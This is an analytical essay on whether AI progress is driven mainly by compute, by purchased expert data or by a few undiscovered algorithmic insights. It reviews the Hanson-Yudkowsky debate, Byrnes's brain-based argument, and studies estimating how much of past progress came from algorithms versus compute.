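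Mercor, which supplies OpenAI and Anthropic, reached annualised revenue of $2 billion in the summer of 2026, twice the level four months earlier, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Contractors receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills. The annualised figure projects a recent month over a whole year, and the revenue Mercor booked was smaller. Qiezi (2026), in *The AI “data factory” behind OpenAI and Anthropic*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, gives $614 million for the first half of the year, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion in November, as its chief executive Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*.

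Competitors are growing too. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports that Handshake passed $1 billion in annualised revenue earlier in 2026 and that Micro1 went from $100 million to $500 million in eight months. Millidge estimated Surge AI's and Scale AI's revenue at around $1 billion each in 2025. The five companies' combined revenue is roughly $5.5 billion a year.

This is less than 1% of the $725 billion that the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026, and well below the $9 billion that OpenAI alone was projected to spend on research and development compute in 2025. Inc. Russia reports that some researchers think spending on data could one day match spending on compute. The totals for data spending leave out data that developers make in-house. Given these figures, the data view can't mean that payments to experts are the main cost of AI today. It is more plausible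 if the cost of data includes the compute that developers use to generate and check it, as Patel intends. But then developers need a lot of hardware to get good data, so the data view and the infrastructure view largely agree about who can compete.

Patel and Millidge both see the industry as a sign that AGI is further off. Millidge compares it with the expert systems of earlier decades, when programmers wrote specialists' knowledge into software by hand. He argues that if developers need so many handmade examples, their models still lack the core ability to learn that an AGI would have, and that covering all human skills this way would be very slow and far too expensive. Patel adds that an AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill with PowerPoint slides. Since developers pay for such skills anyway, he infers that they don't expect to have a model soon that can learn on the job.

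The inference about developers' expectations is weak. A company might expect a much better learner in three years and still pay for data that teaches skills it can sell now. At current prices, the whole industry would only need to earn back a few billion dollars from the data.

### Do rivals catch up by distilling the data?

Patel also takes the speed at which weaker developers catch up as evidence for the data view. He cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. He reasons that catching up would be harder if most progress came from training tricks, which a rival can't distil.

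Patel's argument works only if distillation accounts for most of the catching up. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes Interconnects and works on open models, thinks it accounts for much less. *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* was his response to the technology writer Ben Thompson, who had claimed that distillation was becoming more important as developers did more RL, but his points also apply to Patel's argument.

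In Lambert's account, Chinese developers get around restrictions on American models to obtain the models' reasoning, which they use early in post-training. The datasets contain around a million prompts with high-quality answers. Training on them helps a new model get started, especially in areas where American companies are far ahead, such as advanced physics problems. It is also why some Chinese models claim to be Claude. The developer then has to produce and filter more examples and do extensive RL, where most of the strong capabilities now come from.

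Using a rival's best model to grade attempts during RL would be slow and extremely expensive. In *Open models recap*, a podcast from July 2026, Lambert and Brand mention a final RL run with perhaps 20 to 40 million attempts. The strongest model is also not reliably the best teacher. One of the leading open collections of reasoning examples came from QwQ-32B, a small, older model. Researchers who tried to improve on that collection with stronger teachers have had little success, and nobody knows why.

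Lambert and Brand also point out that if distillation were enough, everyone could easily catch up with GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, two leading Chinese models, by training on their outputs, which hasn't happened. This is a good argument that distillation isn't sufficient, although it might still save a skilled developer several months in some areas.

Patel's other premise, that training methods don't spread, also looks doubtful. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish detailed descriptions of their post-training. In January 2026, Xiaomi's MiMo Flash v2 introduced multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a way of combining several specialised models into one, and DeepSeek's V4 used it in April, according to Interconnects. Both developers are open, so this example doesn't show that closed companies' methods spread as fast. But SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a similar pattern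 for closed companies' methods, in which a leading company makes an advance and others work out what it did and reproduce it, with some help from distillation.

In December 2025, six months before his essay on data, Patel gave a different explanation, suggesting that talent poaching, rumours or reverse engineering might have kept any company from pulling far ahead. Employees who change companies take with them the kind of knowledge that isn't visible through a public interface.

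Other possible causes, including growing compute, don't require data to be the main driver. Lambert and Brand believe Chinese developers have far more compute than they did for their previous generation of models, through smuggled chips, data centres in countries such as Malaysia, and chips made in China. These developers also have fewer customers to serve, which leaves more hardware for research. Lambert suspects that talent and compute may cost less in China, and an engineer at Kimi's developer told him it helps that they only have to catch up with the frontier.

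One rival explanation, that laggards may be buying the same kind of data as the leaders, supports the data view. When Lambert and Brand visited Chinese developers in April 2026, they were surprised by how little outside data these companies seemed to use, though Brand wasn't sure how far to trust what they heard. By July they were hearing of new Chinese data vendors and more demand. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. That figure covers more than RL environments, for which there is no separate estimate.

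Vendors can sell one dataset to several customers. Inc. Russia reports that Micro1 earns gross margins of 80–90% on such ready-made data, though Micro1's founder says the company doesn't sell to Chinese model developers. Developers behind the leaders may also pay less by buying later, as Lambert and Brand suggest. Even if data is the main driver of progress, it could therefore spread quickly without anyone extracting it from a rival's model.

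## The view that a few key insights would be enough

People who think a few key insights would be enough expect AGI to come from a method that nobody has found yet, while those who emphasize infrastructure or data assume it will come from methods much like today's.

Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated this view in late 2008, several years before deep learning became the dominant approach in AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts and a live debate from 2011. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

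### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky thought intelligence depended mostly on architecture, the basic design of a mind, and that good architecture came from deep insights. He guessed that about ten of these separated the AI of the time from human level, and possibly only one or two important ones. A project that found them could build an AI that improved itself and surpassed the rest of the world in weeks or even hours. He didn't think this would take much hardware. He roughly estimated that a 2008 desktop computer could run a mind about as smart as a human's, and that perhaps a 1996 desktop could too.

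Hanson expected progress to be slower and more widely shared. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares the progress Hanson expected to the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines led to railways.

To test Yudkowsky's scenario, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool. It plans to improve a set of tools, use those to make even better tools, and keep the results to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

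The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team had a long head start on one of the most powerful inventions of the century, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software in advance would have changed much. He argued that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

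Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and when earlier wins make later ones easier. It shrinks when information leaks to rivals, who can then copy the leader, and when competitors share standards that help them make sense of the leaks. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't.

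Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's later description of a scenario he doubts, in which a small team with resources that are tiny on a global scale finds one big innovation in AI architecture and quickly pulls ahead. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson argues that the main reason to expect this would be that AI progress is unusually "lumpy", arriving in a few large pieces. Research on innovation in general finds that most of the value comes from many small innovations.

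### How deep learning bears on the debate

Supporters of both men have claimed deep learning as evidence for their side.

Hanson was more accurate about hardware. He wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. That fits the breakthrough of 2012, when researchers used graphics chips to train AlexNet, an image-recognition system, and showed how well a much larger neural network could perform. For most of the following decade, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months. This would have greatly surprised someone who believed in 2008 that a desktop computer was enough.

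Hanson also expected AI designs to converge, which would make improvements easier to share. Nearly all leading language models now use one design, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech and images as well as text. These models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits his belief that accumulated knowledge matters more than architecture. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described GPT-4 as a hundred little improvements on GPT-3 rather than a few big ones.

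Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, a project to build AI by entering facts about the world into a database by hand. Hanson thought it was promising, while Yudkowsky gave it almost no chance. Today's leading models aren't built this way. Yudkowsky also points out that the transformer is a simple design that works across many subjects, and says that Hanson expected AI to need separate training for each one. But in the debate Yudkowsky predicted only that human-level AI would be general, and didn't clearly predict that such a simple network could do so much.

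Another of Yudkowsky's examples is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind released in 2017. It learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, so centuries of human knowledge about the game were unnecessary. Hanson replied that this was very weak evidence, because his view had always allowed narrow programs to improve quickly.

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders imagine sending either modern AI papers or modern hardware back to 2008. They argue that researchers with the papers could have got quite far on the machines they had and then built better ones, while researchers with only the hardware would still have had to invent the methods. This is a reasonable argument that ideas can be scarcer than chips, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky's estimate that a desktop would be enough.

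Deep learning supports part of each position. The core of a language model is simple, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest, but getting good results from it has taken the hardware, human knowledge and long series of refinements that Hanson expected.

### Byrnes's argument from the brain

Steven Byrnes accepts that language models need enormous resources, but he thinks this is because they are the wrong kind of algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he bases his case for a better one on the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes believes the cortex is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random and learns everything from vision to science. Researchers have dozens of theories of what the layers do. If one of them were correct and complete, a programmer could turn it into a simulation with the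 cortex's abilities, but the simulations so far are unimpressive. He concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

Byrnes's next step doesn't depend on his view of the cortex. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information. Evolution also had little time to add much after the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Yet people with the same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, which have no straightforward connection to life on the African savannah. Byrnes infers that the design can't be a long list of special skills.

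Byrnes expects one AGI design to be able to learn any job. Eight billion people have basically the same brain design, and a person can take up industrial design without anyone starting a research project first. On the data view, developers would have to collect examples of industrial design or build a practice environment for it, whereas Byrnes thinks a true AGI would work it out without either.

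Training such a system might also take very little compute. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling study showed that transformers and LSTMs, an older type of neural network, improve with scale at different rates. Byrnes expects the new algorithm to differ much more, so he considers today's scaling laws irrelevant to it. He predicts it will need a thousandth of the training compute of a 2022 language model. Measured against GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, that would be about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. He thinks one gaming chip would be enough but expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which could do that many operations in about 23 days at peak speed.

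Byrnes estimates that it would take 0 to 30 person-years to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning an AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. In *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast scenario, AI developers put in millions of person-years to cross the same gap. Byrnes attributes the difference to how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models imitate human text, so they become useful early but have trouble going beyond what people already know. The new system would have to build up its own understanding, much as AlphaGo Zero worked out Go. By the time it could do intellectual work that language models can't, it would have overcome most of the obstacles. Developers could then make it larger and faster, and let copies share what they had learned.

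He uses children as an example of learning without imitation. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to learn created one, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained on data without grammatical language wouldn't create one.

Byrnes thinks the change from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take two years at most and might happen within a single training run. In an earlier, more cautious essay, *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, he estimated that turning researchers' rough code into fast, reliable tools would take 3 to 6 years. The estimates may be compatible, since he now expects researchers to do much of this work before anyone else takes the method seriously. In 2025, he guessed that somebody would find the method in "probably 5 to 25 years".

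The brain proves that a compact design can learn a huge range of skills, but we can't infer from it how long people will take to understand that design. Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years rests mostly on his belief that the core of intelligence is simple.

### His replies to four objections

Some people argue that if such a powerful method existed, somebody would already have found it. Byrnes admits that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when they could have appeared years earlier, but he mentions exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that became popular in 2025. Mathematicians have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a $1 million prize, yet the proof could still turn out to be elegant. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others provided a simple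 framework.

Causal inference is the most useful of these examples, because capable people had worked on the problem for a long time and the answer was still simple. Suitcase wheels are weak evidence about AI, since no industry was spending billions of dollars a year to invent them. Nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, so it isn't evidence that hard problems can have simple solutions.

A second objection is that language models will reach superintelligence first. Byrnes doesn't believe they ever will, but he doesn't argue for this in the essay. He only says that we will probably find out soon.

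He has less patience with the suggestion that a new method would be just another variety of machine learning. Two machine learning methods can differ greatly in how much compute they need and how they can be controlled.

Others, including Forethought, accept that there is a better method but expect AI agents based on language models to discover it. Byrnes disagrees, because he expects language models to remain useful research tools, like search engines and programming libraries, rather than become independent researchers. He adds that he would be just as worried about the new kind of AI if a language model invented it. That is a fair answer about the danger, but the scenario supports much of the infrastructure view. If millions of AI agents in large data centres make the discovery, the companies that own those centres will probably get it first.

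### Christiano on sudden leaps

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, doubts that a small project will leap ahead of everyone else. In a 2021 online debate with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he argued that an innovation usually has little impact at first, that people then put more money and effort into it, and that by the time it matters, a large industry is making steady progress.

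Christiano discusses Go as an apparent exception to steady progress. Before 2012, Go programs improved by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. About five years later, DeepMind's best program was roughly 3,200 points stronger than the 2012 programs. That gain would have taken 16 years at the old pace, so Go programs were about 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano settled on 10 years after some adjustments, including one for the extra hardware. He agrees that this was a big jump, but says it was possible because so few people had invested in Go before.

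Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' first aeroplane and the atomic bomb as other sudden leaps. Christiano replied that aeroplanes had to become much better before they were important, and that an industry grew up as they improved. He thought the bomb was a better example than almost anything else. But building it took years and tens of billions of dollars, and the country that built it accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

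Yudkowsky answered that AGI would differ from other technologies. Someone with 95% of the technology needed to build a self-replicating organism doesn't get 95% of the impact, or even 10%. If AGI also does little until the last piece is in place, earlier investment won't make the jump more gradual. Christiano's historical cases are good evidence about technologies that are useful before they are complete. Language models are clearly like that, so Yudkowsky's answer is most convincing if AGI comes from a method that nobody is using yet.

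They also disagreed about human evolution. Christiano thinks people are smarter than chimpanzees mainly because their brains are bigger. Yudkowsky objected that large dinosaurs could have supported big brains more easily, and that elephants' brains weigh three to four times as much as ours. He concluded that our ancestors must have had better algorithms. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, pointed out that elephants have fewer synapses, the connections between neurons. Christiano added that both primates and birds had evolved larger brains at an accelerating rate. But Yudkowsky's theory predicts this too, since extra neurons help an animal more if it can use them well. The evidence they discussed fits both theories, so we can't use it to decide whether AGI needs scale or a new design.

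### Greenblatt on weaker versions

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Byrnes in a comment under *Foom & Doom 1*. Even if a much better kind of AI is possible, he expects researchers to build weak and inefficient versions of it first. These would need large clusters, and developers might combine them with language models. He expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

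He argued that a simple core doesn't mean development will be quick. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the essentials of modern language models, yet it took many years of research to develop them.

Greenblatt also disputed how quickly an AI would pass through the human range. He estimated from AlphaGo Zero data that tenfold more compute raised the program's skill by 2 to 4 standard deviations, measured against human Go players. At that rate, going from skilled to strongly superhuman play would take about 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI in general, he expects a gain of only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top humans. If that rate held for the full 5.5 standard deviations, the improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more compute. So even if one gaming chip were enough for a human-level AGI, superintelligence might need a large cluster.

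Much of the exchange was about imitation. Greenblatt expects developers to train early versions of the new system on human data, which would make it useful sooner and its progress more gradual. Byrnes thinks this would interfere with the system's learning, because people learn partly by asking what something means when they don't understand it, instead of repeating it in similar situations. Greenblatt replied that people also learn by imitation, and that training on code already makes language models better at other tasks.

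Another commenter argued that evolution works through small changes that are each useful. The brain's algorithm might therefore consist of 20 separate innovations, and an AI with only some of them would already do something. Byrnes didn't deny that early versions would work a bit, but he argued that language models could already do the same things better, so nobody would be impressed until the system was nearly complete.

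This reply makes his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years more plausible but less informative. The better language models get, the closer a rival method must be to completion before it stands out. The total work could still be very large, with most of it done before anyone notices the method.

Another comment questioned whether there is an undiscovered algorithm at all. Beren Millidge, who has a background in neuroscience, believes that machine-learning researchers have already worked out many of the cortex's secrets. Several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well as it does, but none is much better, which suggests that they share the same limits. A very different algorithm could still exist, but our failure to understand the cortex is weak evidence for one, because neuroscientists might not recognise a familiar algorithm in such unfamiliar hardware.

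### Comparing a human lifetime with a training run

The case for cheap hardware relies on estimates of how much computation the brain does. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes explains an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a long report on the question. Carlsmith estimated that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each passing on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and that a computer would need 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplying these gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, with a central estimate of about 10^15.

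Thirty years is roughly 10^9 seconds, so a brain growing to adulthood does about

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime. Even the top of Carlsmith's range gives a lifetime total of 10^26, a fifth of Grok 4's. A human lifetime of computation is also fairly cheap. One commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay put the price of 3 × 10^23 FLOP at around $200,000. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would cost less than $700,000.

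If the brain is a fair guide, leading AI companies already have far more hardware than they would need to train a human-level AGI with an algorithm as good as the brain's. But nobody has such an algorithm, and the comparison only estimates the hardware needed to use one, not how hard it would be to find.

Cotra used the same calculation in a draft report on AI timelines but gave it a weight of only 5%. According to *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, one of her reasons was that training would be so cheap that a well-funded company could have done it already. Byrnes replies that no company can use an algorithm that doesn't exist yet.

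She also multiplied the result by about 1,000, partly because manufactured products tend to be much less efficient than their natural counterparts. That raises the estimate to 10^27 FLOP, twice the compute of Grok 4, so the comparison depends heavily on this adjustment. Byrnes thinks she counted the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into computer operations.

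In fact, he thinks 10^24 FLOP is too high, since a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm wouldn't have to simulate every neuron. He compares simulating the brain to writing software that imitates the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990. One programmer struggled to make a perfect imitation run on a PC with a clock speed 1,000 times the console's. Versions that were good enough had worked on PCs only about eight times faster than the console.

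He estimates that 10^14 FLOP per second would be more than enough to run an AGI. He also estimates that the brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of a good gaming graphics card. He gives a 75% chance that a single gaming PC from January 2023 could run a human-level AGI at human speed.

The claim that training could run on that PC is harder to justify. At human speed, a system would need thirty years to gain thirty years of experience. Byrnes expects researchers to speed this up by at least a hundredfold, through faster processing, learning from many experiences in parallel, and avoiding the time people waste. His estimate that training would take a couple of weeks on somewhat better hardware requires a speed-up of several hundredfold.

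FLOP also leaves out the movement of data between chips, which can slow a system down more than the arithmetic does. In his earlier essay, Byrnes calculated that a simulation spread over 400 chips would send only about a thousandth of its signals from one chip to another, because most of the brain's connections are short. He isn't an expert on this and warns that the numbers are rough.

Another of his findings is a reason for caution about the comparison. Extrapolating from today's language models, he calculates that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about ten million times lower for brains than for AGI. He says he has no great explanation for the gap. The brain could have a vastly better learning algorithm, or a lifetime could be the wrong thing to compare with a training run.

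A few insights might not be enough, because a baby starts with a learning algorithm that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and the 10^24 FLOP include none of that search. People might be able to skip most of the search by working out the finished design. Azerbayev (2022) calls this assumption the "legibility hypothesis" and presents it as a dialogue. One speaker, Gottfried, puts the chance that people can reverse-engineer the algorithm at 95%. He argues that a single programmer wrote the interpreter that runs the Python language, so the whole field should be able to work out a small part of the genome. Another, Edmund, says 1%, because nothing in evolution favoured designs that people could understand. He would rather use huge amounts of compute to let machines find the algorithm. The two could disagree about whether to build data centres even if both believed that the brain's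 algorithm is compact and needs little compute to run.

### Sutskever and LeCun on the need for research

Some prominent researchers think new ideas are the bottleneck but don't expect a basement project to overtake the industry. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, described it to Patel in November 2025 as an "age of research" company. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expected another age of research from 2026. He predicted that making models 100 times larger would make a difference but wouldn't transform what they can do.

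The Decoder (2025) reports that he wants models to learn more efficiently, as people do. He has ideas for how to do this, but said he couldn't discuss them freely. He later clarified that today's methods would keep improving, but that "something important" would still be missing.

His view is hard to test because developers increase compute and change their methods at the same time. It also suits his company, which has raised $3 billion and can't outspend the largest developers. Still, he once believed in scaling and helped lead OpenAI's turn to it.

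Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is more sceptical of language models and doesn't think they will lead to human-level intelligence. He wants to build systems that learn how the physical world works and use that knowledge to plan. Neither his view nor Sutskever's implies that the resulting system would run on a gaming chip.

### Three separate claims

Byrnes claims that AGI is only a few insights away, that a small group can find them, and that the resulting system will need little hardware. Yudkowsky combined much the same claims in 2008. But any one of these claims could be true without the others.

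AGI might be only a few insights away even if no small group can find them. Edmund suggests that the missing algorithm could be short but so unlike anything people understand that only a huge automated search would find it. Or its advantages might show up only in very large experiments. Using the algorithm could also take a lot of hardware, just as building the first nuclear bomb took the Manhattan Project even though the idea of a chain reaction is simple.

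A small group might also succeed if many pieces are missing. One person could write Python's interpreter, even though it wasn't a single deep insight. In AI, a small team could combine many published ideas that nobody had put together properly, though it might then need someone else's data centre to train the result. Eight researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, and companies now spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a single model that uses it.

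The finished system could need little hardware even if Hanson is right that progress comes from many people making many small improvements. Christiano has pointed out that a chess program can beat any human with less computation than an insect's brain uses, but it took researchers decades to learn how to write one. AGI could likewise start in a giant data centre and run on a gaming PC years later, after thousands of engineers had made it more efficient. The low hardware requirements would then help those who came later, but would not have helped anyone build AGI first.

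## How much past progress came from compute, data and better algorithms

Language models have improved enormously since 2012, and supporters of each view credit a different input. Dividing the credit is hard because developers bought more chips, gathered better text and changed their methods at the same time. Researchers have tried to estimate each input's contribution by statistically comparing hundreds of published models, and by training small models with old and new methods.

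### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the figure that much of the later work tries to explain. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each one predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, two standard test collections. Their formula is the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues with the calendar year added. A model with N parameters, published in year Y, counts as having

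N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y0))

effective parameters. Y0 is a reference year and g is the rate at which methods improve. They treated training text the same way, with its own rate. If newer models predict text better than older ones of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, the fit gives a higher g.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extending this trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency (later papers often give the dates as 2012 to 2023). Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years.

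Gains like these multiply, so researchers compare them on a log scale. If one change brings a 10-fold gain and another a 1,000-fold gain, the total is 10,000-fold, or four powers of ten, and the first change accounts for one of the four. Measured this way, compute accounts for about 58% of the growth from 2014 to 2023 and better algorithms for about 42%.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each input reduced the prediction error, averaging over the orders in which the inputs could have improved. By this estimate, compute accounted for 60–95% of the reduction. Better efficiency explained about a third of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2018 transformer, but only 7% of the improvement from that transformer to GPT-3.

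The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000. The total is also very sensitive to the rate. Nine years of halving every 14.3 months, the slow end of their confidence interval, would give a gain of about 190, while halving every 4.5 months would give about 17 million. The method also can't distinguish better text from better use of the same text, so some of the "algorithmic" gain may come from better data.

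### Looking for the gain in experiments

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by training models themselves. They started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and swapped individual components for older versions, a procedure called ablation. For each swap, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the savings were modest:

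| Newer component | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding, a way to represent word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | under 1.05× |

They then compared the complete modern transformer with an LSTM, the network most language researchers used before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, whereas a transformer can look back directly at every earlier token. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, predicts a 21.7-fold saving, but the actual saving was 7.9-fold.

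The gains overlap because how well a component works depends on the others it is combined with. When Gundlach and colleagues put several old components back together, the resulting "retro" transformer did better than tests of each component alone had suggested. They compare this to a modern car with a Model T engine, which might run worse than a real Model T. Forecasters therefore can't calculate total progress by multiplying published improvements of 20% or 50% each.

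Other researchers' work suggests gains of about 2× from mixture of experts (a design that sends each token through only some of the model's parameters), up to 3× from better data, and about 1.6× from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these together with the 7.9× gain gives about 76×, or about 1/290 of 22,000×.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the shortfall by scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and fitted a curve to each. After they subtracted the error that no model can avoid, the transformer's error fell in proportion to C^−0.093, where C is training compute, and the LSTM's in proportion to C^−0.067. To match a transformer trained with C_T operations, an LSTM needs compute proportional to

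C_T^(0.093/0.067) ≈ C_T^1.39

Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies the LSTM's disadvantage by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a fairly high error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times. But the retro transformer improved with scale almost as quickly as the modern one, so the tested changes since 2017 improve efficiency by about the same factor at any scale.

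The other change that becomes more valuable with scale is Chinchilla's correction to the balance between model size and the amount of training text, because the older balance wasted more compute as models grew.

At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the compute budget for 2023, their estimate of the total gain since the LSTM is

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

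They report a total of 3,360 before rounding, and the 22,000 is about 6.5 times as large. The transformer accounts for 72% of their total on a log scale, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%. At 10^16 FLOP, the same improvements may give only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give over ten years.

Some of what looks like steady progress in algorithms may be growth in compute. If researchers had invented nothing after the transformer and developers had only trained bigger ones each year, the measured gain over the LSTM would still have risen. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that mixture-of-experts transformers get 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but stay only twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

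Their experiments were very small. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND rule, so they extrapolated by a factor of about 65,000. When they varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the error at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain across this range, so the ranking is more robust than the total. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time on LSTMs, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

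In the comments under Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, one reader objected that Gundlach's study tested only about six innovations when the field has produced more than 40, many of them in recent models from DeepSeek and Kimi. Gundlach replied that the study aimed to explain progress up to the first half of 2023, and that the reader's main examples, which he considers important, came later. His results are therefore good evidence about progress before mid-2023 but weak evidence about progress since then, when developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning.

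Another reader doubted that Ho and colleagues had mistaken growth in compute for better algorithms. Their data include many models from after 2018, trained with different amounts of compute. If methods had stopped improving, later models would have done no better than earlier ones with the same compute, and the fit should have shown that. This is right in principle, but compute and publication date rise together in the data, so their effects are hard to separate with any statistical method.

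### Compute and "secret sauce" among 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied a more recent period, October 2022 to March 2025. They collected the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. They then used a regression to predict each score from the model's training compute, release period and developer. The release period's effect represents methods that the whole field shares, and the developer's effect represents "secret sauce", such as private datasets or better engineering. They attribute whatever the regression can't predict to the particular model.

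They measured scores in log-odds, because a score can't rise above 100%. Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by 0.789, enough to take a model from 50% to about 69%. Models in the latest period had log-odds 0.692 higher than similar models in the earliest. Dividing this gain by the effect of compute gives a compute saving of 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5 times. The midpoints of the two periods are roughly 1.6 years apart, so the saving is about 3.5 times per year.

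Developers differed by much more. DeepSeek used its compute about 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft used its compute about 60 times as efficiently. Even within one company, after adjusting for release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match a model at the 90th. Across all 809 models, training compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores.

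At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. They compare the best model of their first period, which they identify as Meta's Llama 2 70B, with GPT-4.5, the best of their last. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between the two. A quick check on the log scale gives a similar answer:

log 5,000 / (log 5,000 + log 7.5) = 3.70 / (3.70 + 0.88) ≈ 81%

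This depends heavily on the two models they chose. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4.5's training compute, so they used an outside estimate that works out to about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That would be eight times the compute of Grok 4, which several months later Epoch AI called the largest run to date. The newsletter essay by tmychow put GPT-4.5 at only ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, or about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. With that figure, compute grew about 250-fold from Llama 2 70B, and the share attributed to compute falls to 73%.

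Starting the comparison with Llama 2 70B is also a problem, because OpenAI had already released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. If the comparison starts with GPT-4 instead, compute grew about tenfold and its share of progress is only 53%. Compute may well have been the largest single input, but these data don't establish that it accounted for 80–90% of progress at the frontier.

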